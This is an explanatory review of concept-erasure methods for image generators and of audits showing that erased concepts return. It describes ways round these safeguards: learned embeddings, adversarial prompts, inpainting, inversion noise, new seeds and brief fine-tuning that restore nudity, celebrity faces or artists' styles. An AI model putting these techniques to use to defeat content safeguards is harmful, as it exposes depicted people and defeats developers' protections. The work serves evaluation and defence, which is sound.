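# Using internal features of image generators to audit concept removal and content filters

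## How image generators work and how concepts are removed from them

A text-to-image generator uses neural networks to turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of the generators that researchers have studied closely are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can depict many things the developers would rather keep out, including nudity, violence, real people, protected characters and the styles of living painters. Researchers call these things "concepts", and they use the same word for the harmless objects they test their methods on, such as cats and golf balls. Concept erasure means changing a trained generator so that it stops depicting one chosen concept while the rest of its output stays the same.

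Researchers usually test whether a concept has been removed by prompting for it and counting how often it still appears in the images. This test can't distinguish between two reasons a generator might stop drawing bicycles. It may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still have the ability but no longer connect it to the word "bicycle". Following the steps from word to picture shows how one can happen without the other.

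### From the prompt to the picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most erasure research. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow (generating 50,000 images took about five days on one GPU). The newer design adds two networks, together called an autoencoder. The encoder shrinks a picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into a picture. All the diffusion happens on the latent grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 positions wide.

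Training takes the latent of a real image, mixes in a known amount of noise, and adjusts a network to predict that noise from the mixture. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction with weights $\theta$. A network that can predict the noise can also take it away, and generation uses it for that:

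1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word.
2. A random number generator fills a latent grid with pure noise. The starting number, called the seed, fixes this noise, so experimenters can give two models the same prompt and the same noise and compare the results image by image.
3. The denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion has a shape called a U-Net, predicts the noise in the grid, and the sampler subtracts a part of it. This repeats, often 50 times.
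4. The decoder turns the finished latent into a picture in a single pass.

The prompt enters at stage 3, through layers called cross-attention. At each of them the network computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ denotes the U-Net's activations at that point, $\tau(y)$ the encoded prompt, and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The layer compares the query at each position in the image with the key of every word, then gives that position a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ are applied to the encoded prompt. These matrices are small compared with the whole network, and several of the best-known erasure methods change nothing else.

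One more piece of the sampler matters, because two safeguards reuse it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to generate images both with and without a class label, such as a breed of dog, by dropping the label at random. Text-to-image models do the same with captions. At every sampling step the network then makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

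$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. With a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 the sampler overshoots in that direction, so that the picture fits the prompt more closely and the results vary less. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1+w$.)

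Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, in which words and image patches pass through the same attention layers, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. They also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which the latent should move) instead of the noise that older models predict. Another family, which includes Infinity, does not use diffusion and builds the image as a sequence of tokens from coarse to fine. Erasure methods built for older models have to be adapted to these newer ones. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original form of ESD, the first weight edit described below, incompatible with the sampler of Stable Diffusion 3. One of the baselines in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD's loss to velocities and adds a second term that weakens attention to the concept's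 words.

### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can add safeguards at four points: by filtering the training data, editing the weights after training, altering the sampling process, or putting filters around the model to check prompts and finished images. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups safeguards in nearly the same way and argues for editing the weights. Retraining Stable Diffusion on a cleaned dataset took more than 150,000 GPU-hours, and filters and sampling changes work only when users access the model through the developer's own service.

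That last point depends on white-box access, which is permission to read a model's weights and activations as well as its output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access and can delete an image filter or an extra line in the sampler, since both are separate pieces of code. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) call such safeguards external. They also count modules attached to an otherwise frozen model as external, because detaching the module restores the old behaviour. An internal method changes the model's own weights or structure, so there is no separate part to switch off, but traces of the concept may remain in the model. Auditors also need white-box access to look for them.

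### The erasure methods

The earliest of the methods that later studies compare leaves the weights alone. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, adds a term to the guidance formula. Besides the user's prompt $c_p$ the sampler holds a fixed text $c_S$ that lists unwanted content ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on through nudity and weapons), and it computes

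$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\right],\qquad \gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

where $s_g$ is the guidance scale. The picture moves toward the prompt and away from the list. The weight $\mu$ is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling toward unwanted content, so a harmless prompt should come through almost unchanged, and a warm-up period leaves the first steps free so that the overall composition survives. SLD needs no training. It also relies on the model's own ability to depict the things on the list, which has to stay intact for the term to work. Nobody could call that removal, and its designers spoke of suppressing content during generation.

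Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted an edit that users could not switch off, so they moved the guidance idea out of the sampler and into the weights. Their method is ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It starts from the aim of making an image less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

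with $\theta^*$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns $P(c\mid x)$ into a ratio of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and rewriting each gradient as a noise prediction gives a target for training:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

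This is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$, so it is called negative guidance. In each round, the copy being edited generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen original predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without it. The formula combines these two predictions into a target, and training adjusts the copy's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. A thousand rounds are enough, and they require only the concept's name and no outside images.

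The effects of erasure depend heavily on which weights are tuned. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u tunes everything in the U-Net except those layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, because its effect depends on the prompt naming the artist and it leaves other styles nearly unchanged. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed features of other painters' styles. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, since many prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. Their explanation, which matters for every later audit, is that the original model's self-attention layers (which relate parts of the picture to each other) contribute the features of a car whether or not the word "car" is in the prompt. ESD-x leaves those layers unchanged. Even so, Gandikota and colleagues presented erasure as permanent and safe against a user who has the weights, a stronger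 claim than their pictures could support.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does without training. It treats $W_K$ and $W_V$ as lookup tables that turn a word's embedding (its vector from the text encoder) into a key or a value, and it rewrites some of the entries. For concepts to erase, $c_i\in E$, the developer picks a destination $c_i^*$, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. For concepts to keep, $c_j\in P$, the output should stay put. The new matrix minimises

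$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

and since this is a least-squares problem, a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once, up to a point. With 100 artists erased, FID (a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better) was 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the original model, but with 500 erased it rose to 72.40. This is neat engineering, but the equations alone give reason to doubt that it removes the concepts, because the edit only changes what certain embeddings map to and leaves everything downstream of that mapping in place.

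Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned that doubt into a method, RECE. After a UCE edit they look for a new embedding $c'$ which the edited matrices treat as the original ones treated the erased word $c$:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

This also has a direct solution. The last term keeps $c'$ small, because erasing a large $c'$ damages unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues gave the new embedding for "nudity" to a UCE model that generated landscapes when prompted with the word itself, and it generated nudes again. RECE therefore erases $c'$ as well and then looks for the next such embedding. It repeats this three times for nudity and once for a style, which takes about three seconds in total.

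RECE's designers generated one image for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, then counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 646 detections, SLD at a medium setting 354, UCE 186, ESD-u 121 and RECE 66. RECE did best in its designers' own test, but it wasn't perfect.

MACE, short for mass concept erasure, also removes traces of a concept from the other words in a prompt, which simpler edits miss. In an encoded prompt, each word's vector carries some information about its neighbours. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-text marker, the model still generated a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit, like UCE's, that changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, these become what they would have been had the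 prompt mentioned the sky instead. Next, MACE trains a LoRA, a small add-on to the weight matrices, for each concept, using eight generated images to push the concept's attention toward zero in the region where the object appears. Training favours the later denoising steps because the early ones settle only a vague outline that many faces share, and erasing one celebrity called Paul should not affect other Pauls. A final least-squares step merges the add-ons into a single set of weights. MACE erases up to 100 concepts this way.

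*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) extends the search in RECE and splits the work into two stages. The first uses adversarial training, which alternates between attack and defence, to collect embeddings that still bring the concept back. The second erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning against those embeddings, using an anchor concept to limit the harm to other concepts. STEREO resists attack better than the earlier methods but does more damage to unrelated concepts. In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.8% of a STEREO model's images, against 70.4% for ESD-u and 75.0% for UCE. *ActErase* (2026) reports the same weakness when STEREO erases objects.

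### What researchers use in 2026

Most of these methods are old by the field's standards, and so is the model they edit, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. Researchers still commonly use both for comparison. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compares a new method with ESD, UCE, RECE, STEREO and others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x, UCE and RECE as baselines. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues audited ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and the more recent SPEED and SDErasure. Their main comparison also used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

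Newer erasure methods take several approaches. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeatedly applies a direct update like UCE's, producing sparse weight matrices, in which many entries are zero. ActErase redirects activations during generation and requires no training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) erases concepts from flow-matching models by optimising a reward. Kumar and colleagues work on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, which all have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model. They replace that layer with one whose parts they can disable concept by concept. Methods for current architectures therefore exist, but the comparable evidence comes from several years of tests of the same few erasers on the old U-Net, so applying an audit result to a 2026 generator means extrapolating from one architecture to another.

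### Activations and sparse autoencoders

White-box access lets an auditor read the numbers a network computes while it produces an image, as well as see the finished image. The numbers computed at an internal layer are called an activation. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) recorded the output of single cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each denoising step, such a block produces a vector of 1,280 numbers for each position in a 16 by 16 grid, so an image made in 50 steps yields 12,800 vectors from one block. Single numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own, because the network uses each one to represent many unrelated things.

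A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for taking such vectors apart. It is a small network, separate from the generator, that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the Top-K form, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b_d$$

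and training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction. The encoder matrix $W_e$ gives every dictionary entry a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions, and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, and $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, often several times more.

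Older SAEs did not use TopK and instead enforced sparsity by penalizing the sum of the feature strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that this penalty shrinks every strength toward zero, including useful ones, while TopK sets the number of active features directly. Even with TopK, some features can die, meaning that no input ever activates them. Cywiński and Deja add a second loss term to bring these features back into use.

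Suppose that the generator is drawing a bicycle, and that at one position on the front wheel the activation has only three numbers, $h=(3,\,2,\,0.5)$. The dictionary has four directions:

| Feature | Direction | Score for $h$ | Strength after TopK, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets are zero, so each score is the dot product of $h$ and the feature's direction (for feature 4, $0.6\times 2+0.8\times 0.5=1.6$). The decoder adds three times the first direction to twice the second, which gives $\hat h=(3,\,2,\,0)$. The squared error is $0.5^2=0.25$. If feature 1 is active on wheels across many pictures, and feature 2 on metal tubing, then the three numbers in $h$ can be read as wheel with strength 3 and tubing with strength 2.

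The loss favors accurate reconstruction from a few features, whether or not those features match anything a person would name, such as wheels. Researchers have to check for a match afterwards, feature by feature. Cywiński and Deja found that only a small fraction of their features responded strongly to one concept, and they erased that concept by making those features negative while the model generated an image. An auditor can use the same kind of dictionary to measure how strongly a concept's features respond, without changing the model.

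### Suppression and removal

When a generator stops drawing bicycles, the concept may be only suppressed, or it may have been removed. Suppression means that the concept doesn't appear under ordinary prompts. Removal means that the model no longer has what it needs to produce the concept. Removal implies suppression but not the reverse, so a test with ordinary prompts can only establish suppression. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that steer the model around a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce it.

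Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with several methods, and used classifiers to check the images for the erased concept. On ordinary prompts, ESD-u and gradient ascent (training to make the concept's images less likely) gave similar results, with the concept appearing in 1.0% and 0.6% of images. When Lu and colleagues searched for an input vector that would bring the concept back, the figure rose to 31.8% for ESD-u but stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent. This resistance may partly reflect general damage to the gradient-ascent models, which also did badly on unrelated concepts, with 52.2% recognisable against 70.4% for ESD-u.

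Shi and colleagues similarly point out that two erasure procedures can suppress a concept equally well but change the model's activations in different ways. In the bicycle example, two edited models may both produce an empty street for the prompt "a bicycle in the street". Feature 1 may have dropped from 3 to 0 in one model but stayed at 3 in the other, where a later layer steers the image away from a bicycle. This raises the questions of whether measurements inside the models can distinguish them, and how much such measurements would prove about what someone could still get either model to draw.

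## Evidence that erased concepts come back

The simplest test of whether an edited model can still draw a bicycle is to change something other than the plain wording of the prompt and look at the new images. If the bicycle reappears, researchers call it recovery. A tester can search for a different text input, give the model part of an image, alter the sampling path, or train the weights a little further. Researchers have studied all four methods, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most studies use a separate classifier, called a detector, to decide whether a finished image shows the concept.

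Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven erasure methods on ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The methods were UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and Task Vector. Task Vector first fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

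### Avoidance and destruction

A diffusion model still draws a coherent picture when given a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent image without a church is weak evidence that an edit has left the model unable to draw churches. Lu and colleagues propose two ways such an edit may work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers sampling, but the model can still produce churches as readily as before if another process brings sampling near them. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers sampling toward a church, but the edit has made pictures of churches improbable, so sampling ends at a nearby image that is still probable.

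If erasure works by avoidance, the concept should come back through any route that bypasses the prompt, and the substitute images should vary, because nothing steers the model to a particular alternative. If it works by destruction, the concept should not come back through any route, the substitutes should resemble each other, and the model should get worse at generating concepts close to the erased one.

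To check the substitutes, Lu and colleagues made each edit gradually stronger and tracked the images using CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a common space where their similarity can be measured. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved away from the original concept roughly in step with the strength of the edit, and often converged on one alternative. Under ESD, they drifted toward whatever the model draws without a prompt and then changed little. This fits the two accounts but is only weak evidence for them, since avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as Lu and colleagues concede. The recovery tests are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which covers unrelated concepts and where higher is better. The detector recognised the concept in 78.0%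 of the original model's images.

| Method | Plain prompts | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompts | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
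| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

### Changing the text input

The learned-embedding test leaves the edited model frozen and adjusts only the vector for one invented word, until that word makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures. With UCE the concept went from 4.4% of images to 71.2%, which is nearly the original model's rate and about what UCE's equations would lead one to expect. RECE closes off some of the alternative embeddings, and the concept still returned in 58.2% of images. STEREO, whose training collects and erases embeddings of just this kind, rose only to 6.3%. (Whether recovery proves that the model had kept the concept is a separate question, because a learned vector can carry information of its own.)

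Adversarial prompts are harder to use than a search over arbitrary vectors, because they must be built from existing pieces of text. They recovered less than the vector search did from UCE, ESD and RECE, but more from gradient ascent and Task Vector, so the less restricted test isn't always the stronger one.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, found the same pattern with other concepts and another detector. They erased ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, and used an object detector to count the images that still showed the erased category. With plain prompts, the rate for ESD was 26.5%, far more than the roughly 1% in Lu and colleagues' test, partly because 59% of images still showed cars after cars were erased. Using a learned embedding raised the rate to 91.1% for ESD, and from 18.5% to 90.4% for UCE. Receler, an eraser trained against adversarial prompts,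 had a rate of 14.8% when Weng and colleagues used such prompts, but 56.0% with a learned embedding.

Recovery depends heavily on access to the edited model's weights. When Weng and colleagues learned the embedding on the original model and then gave it to the edited one, as an outsider without white-box access might, recovery fell to 41.2% for ESD and 12.4% for Receler. Slightly perturbing the example images brought recovery for ESD back up to 74.0%.

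Recovering an erased concept doesn't always require a search. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five erasure methods and five kinds of concept, reports that erased concepts return when a prompt describes them indirectly. Most evaluations use fixed lists of direct prompts, and *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points to evidence that using such lists overestimates robustness.

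Erased concepts can also return in video models. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested three text-to-video models by searching for a few invented words that would bring back an erased concept, using clips generated by the original model as references. The search also compares the clean video that the model predicts with the reference clip. Without this comparison, a search for a dog may find words that produce the grass and leashes that often appear with dogs, rather than a dog. The table shows the percentage of output in which the detector found nudity after erasure and after the search.

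| Video model | Original | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

Negative prompting and SAFREE act only during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the return of nudity is expected. T2VUnlearning does change the weights, which makes its results more informative. Its recovery ranges from about one percentage point to almost thirteen. Xie and colleagues conclude that erasure is more robust the deeper it intervenes in the model, which is plausible, but they tested only one method at each depth.

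For objects, the recovery is smaller and less certain. On CogVideoX-2B, the detector recognised the object in 7.4% of T2VUnlearning's output before the search and 10.3% after it, compared with 56.2% for the original model. But human raters' average score for whether the object was present fell from 0.695 to 0.515, and their scores for erased celebrities also fell. On Wan2.2-5B, however, raters and the detector both found that nudity had returned under SAFREE.

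Xie and colleagues also scored every frame separately, because a concept that is absent at the start of a clip may appear later. Under negative prompting and SAFREE, nudity scores rose over the clip even without a search. The rise was slight. Under negative prompting on CogVideoX-2B, the scores averaged 0.257 with a variance across frames of about 0.0001, so a typical frame was within 0.01 of the average. Parachutes appeared and disappeared during the clip, and after the search their scores peaked at frames 3, 9 and 11 of 17. An audit that checked only the opening frames could miss these later appearances. T2VUnlearning kept parachute scores near zero throughout, and erased celebrities showed no such return. Most of the evidence that concepts come back in later frames therefore concerns safeguards that don't change the model's weights.

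A search can also fail because it was done poorly. When Xie and colleagues started their search from random numbers, the T2VUnlearning model produced nudity at a rate of 19.4%, no more than before the search. Starting from the embedding of the concept's name raised the rate to 28.9%, so an auditor who tried only the random start would have wrongly passed the model. Using 200 reference clips instead of 100 lowered the rate to 23.5%.

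### Changing the visual context

An edited model may also restore an erased concept when completing a picture that already contains cues to it. Lu and colleagues took images of each concept, blanked out a central square and had the edited models fill it in. The detector then recognised the concept in 69.1% of the images completed by models edited with UCE and 61.7% of those completed by models edited with gradient ascent. These rates are weak evidence that erasure failed, because the detector judged the whole picture, and the square covers only about a fifth of it. The original model generated the rest.

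CLIP similarity inside the square is a fairer measure. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had resisted the learned embeddings almost as well as STEREO, yet it filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*.

In the completion test, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. When the edited model took over after 10 steps, the concept appeared in 62.1% of UCE's images and 21.2% of STEREO's. The unfinished image isn't enough by itself to produce the concept, since the gradient-ascent models received the same unfinished images and produced it in only 3.2% of cases. They aren't a neutral comparison, though, because their training may push them away from the concept. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10, which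 suggests that it mainly blocks the concept early in denoising.

Image-editing tools can supply a much stronger hint by running the sampler backwards from a finished picture to find starting noise that leads back to it. Weng and colleagues gave such noise to the edited models with an empty prompt, and the concept appeared in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. Naming the concept in the prompt lowered the rates, but they stayed above 50%. The edits apparently worked best when the prompt contained the erased word.

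These figures are among the highest in the benchmark but probably the least informative about what the models retain, because the noise already encodes a picture of the object. When Weng and colleagues replaced the noise in the object's region with fresh noise partway through sampling, ESD's rate dropped from 92.9% to 35.1%. The weakness is still serious in practice, because people routinely use this editing technique.

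### Changing the sampling path

Erased concepts can also come back without any change to the prompt or the weights. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise after each denoising step so that sampling could depart from its usual path. They made 24 versions of each picture at different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. The concept then appeared in 30.7% of images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE. Picking the best of 24 raises these rates, but a standard sampler that adds ordinary amounts of noise already gave 20.4%, 13.0% and 16.9% for the same three methods, while the usual deterministic sampler gives figures close to zero. For UCE, most of the recovery therefore came from a setting that any user might choose. In one case, the extra noise brought back a church after both text searches had failed.

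An even smaller change, using a different random seed, can also bring an erased concept back. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark through models edited to remove nudity, using the benchmark's fixed seed. They set aside every prompt that produced nudity and ran the others with 20 new seeds. Nudity returned in 1% of these images for SalUn, which edits only the weights most relevant to the concept, 7% for ESD, 22% for MACE, 25% for UCE and 55% for Forget-Me-Not. The Forget-Me-Not figure is weaker evidence that erased concepts return, because the method had hardly erased nudity to begin with. With the fixed seed, it failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, compared with 169 for the original model.

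The total failure rate barely depended on the number of seeds. ESD failed in 14.0% of images with the fixed seed and 12.75% with twenty seeds. Testing one seed per prompt can therefore give a fair estimate of how often a model fails overall, but it can't establish that any particular prompt is safe. A developer who tests each prompt only once may miss prompts that fail with other seeds.

### Changing the weights

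Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used short fine-tuning to restore ten objects that ESD or UCE had erased. They tried two procedures. One reverses the direction of ESD's training, so that it strengthens the concept, and the other is DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. A detector recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's images and 0.5% of ESD's. Reversed training brought ESD to 76.7%, and DreamBooth brought it to 47.0%. UCE went from 11.2% to 48.8% and 58.3%. (Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.0% in place of 48.8%, but their ten results average 48.8%.)

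The recovery procedures took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. However, Liu and Zhang timed them only on the cassette player, which the detector recognised in just 6.75% of even the original model's images, so the timing is weak evidence of how long a convincing recovery takes. After DreamBooth, the similarity of an ESD model's pictures to Caravaggio's style was 0.971, compared with only 0.226 for the original model's. The training pictures must therefore have added something that the original model lacked.

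Fine-tuning on pictures that don't show the erased concept avoids much of this difficulty. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the edited models on random pictures of other celebrities. An ESD model's portraits of the erased people were recognisable 14.4% of the time before this training and 95.0% after it. For MACE, the recognition rate rose from 4.2% to 39.1%. When three objects were erased and the models were trained on pictures of other objects, the rate for ESD rose from 19.2% to 99.0%, while the rate for MACE stayed below 5%.

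Nobody in these experiments was trying to undo the erasure, and recovery took very little training. In one MACE test, 20 steps on 250 images were enough for some recovery. Sometimes an erased object appeared when the prompt asked for another one, as when a request for an airplane produced a car. The "unrelated" training images came from the same domain as the erased concepts and showed other faces or other objects. Training on other faces presumably helps a model to draw a face.

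Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model of denoising. Let $C$ be the set of directions that the erased concept occupied, and $S$ the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights $W$, with $P_C$ and $P_S$ the projections onto them. If the erasure was perfect, so that $P_CW=0$, then at a step where noise makes up a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the input,

$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\rVert_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S)$$

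The left side is the part of the first training update that points back into the erased directions. When $\gamma$ is positive, training on other pictures immediately starts to refill those directions. A second bound shows that the weights can change a lot even when this part is small, if the new pictures vary little along the erased directions.

The bound in Suriyakumar and colleagues' paper is too weak to prove their conclusion that any overlap between $S$ and $C$ makes some recovery inevitable. Since $\gamma$ is a smallest eigenvalue, it is zero whenever a direction in $S$ is perpendicular to $C$, and the inequality then does not guarantee any recovery. The bound explains how recovery can happen, but the evidence that it usually does comes from the experiments.

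*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same geometry as a defence. It estimates which updates would restore the erased concept, using concepts the developer wants to keep, and blocks those updates. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that a style erased with two older methods, SalUn and SDD, came back after training on the remaining data. It found that recovery was clearest with a random mixture of images, and only minor with its own method.

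UCE is the exception among the older erasers. After the UCE model was trained on other celebrities, the erased ones appeared in 0.4% of its images, up from 0.1%, and its results on the other tasks barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this is because UCE edits the cross-attention weights directly. I think this is at least partly right, because training on other people's portraits does little to reconnect an erased name to its face. The model may still be able to generate the face, which would explain why UCE did so badly when Lu and colleagues searched for other inputs that would produce erased concepts.

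### Robustness and damage to other concepts

In Lu and colleagues' comparison of seven erasure methods, the ones that resisted the text searches also did the most harm to the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. Ranking the methods by how much a learned embedding recovers the erased concept gives almost the same order as ranking them by how well they preserve unrelated ones. UCE was the least robust method but preserved unrelated concepts best, while gradient ascent was the most robust and preserved them worst.

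General damage to the model doesn't fully explain the robustness. A gradient-ascent model still generated recognisable images of unrelated concepts about half the time but almost never generated the erased one, even with a learned embedding, so the damage is concentrated on the target. The damage also spreads to related concepts, and for some of them it isn't clear that this is a mistake. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken the related style of Edvard Munch, and current methods don't let a developer decide.

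The apparent damage depends on the metric. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured the CLIP similarity between pictures and their prompts. STEREO scored 24.74 against 25.75 for the original model, which suggests almost no harm. Lu and colleagues' CLIP scores for unrelated concepts were also close, at 29.0 for STEREO and 31.2 for UCE, even though their detector found a gap of 22 percentage points. CLIP does register severe damage. SAeUron, the feature-based eraser from Cywiński and Deja, erased every target in the 2026 comparison, but its CLIP score fell to 14.07. Averages can also hide specific harms. *EMMA* reports that edited models struggle with harmless concepts that look like the erased one, and that some edits amplify gender and ethnicity bias.

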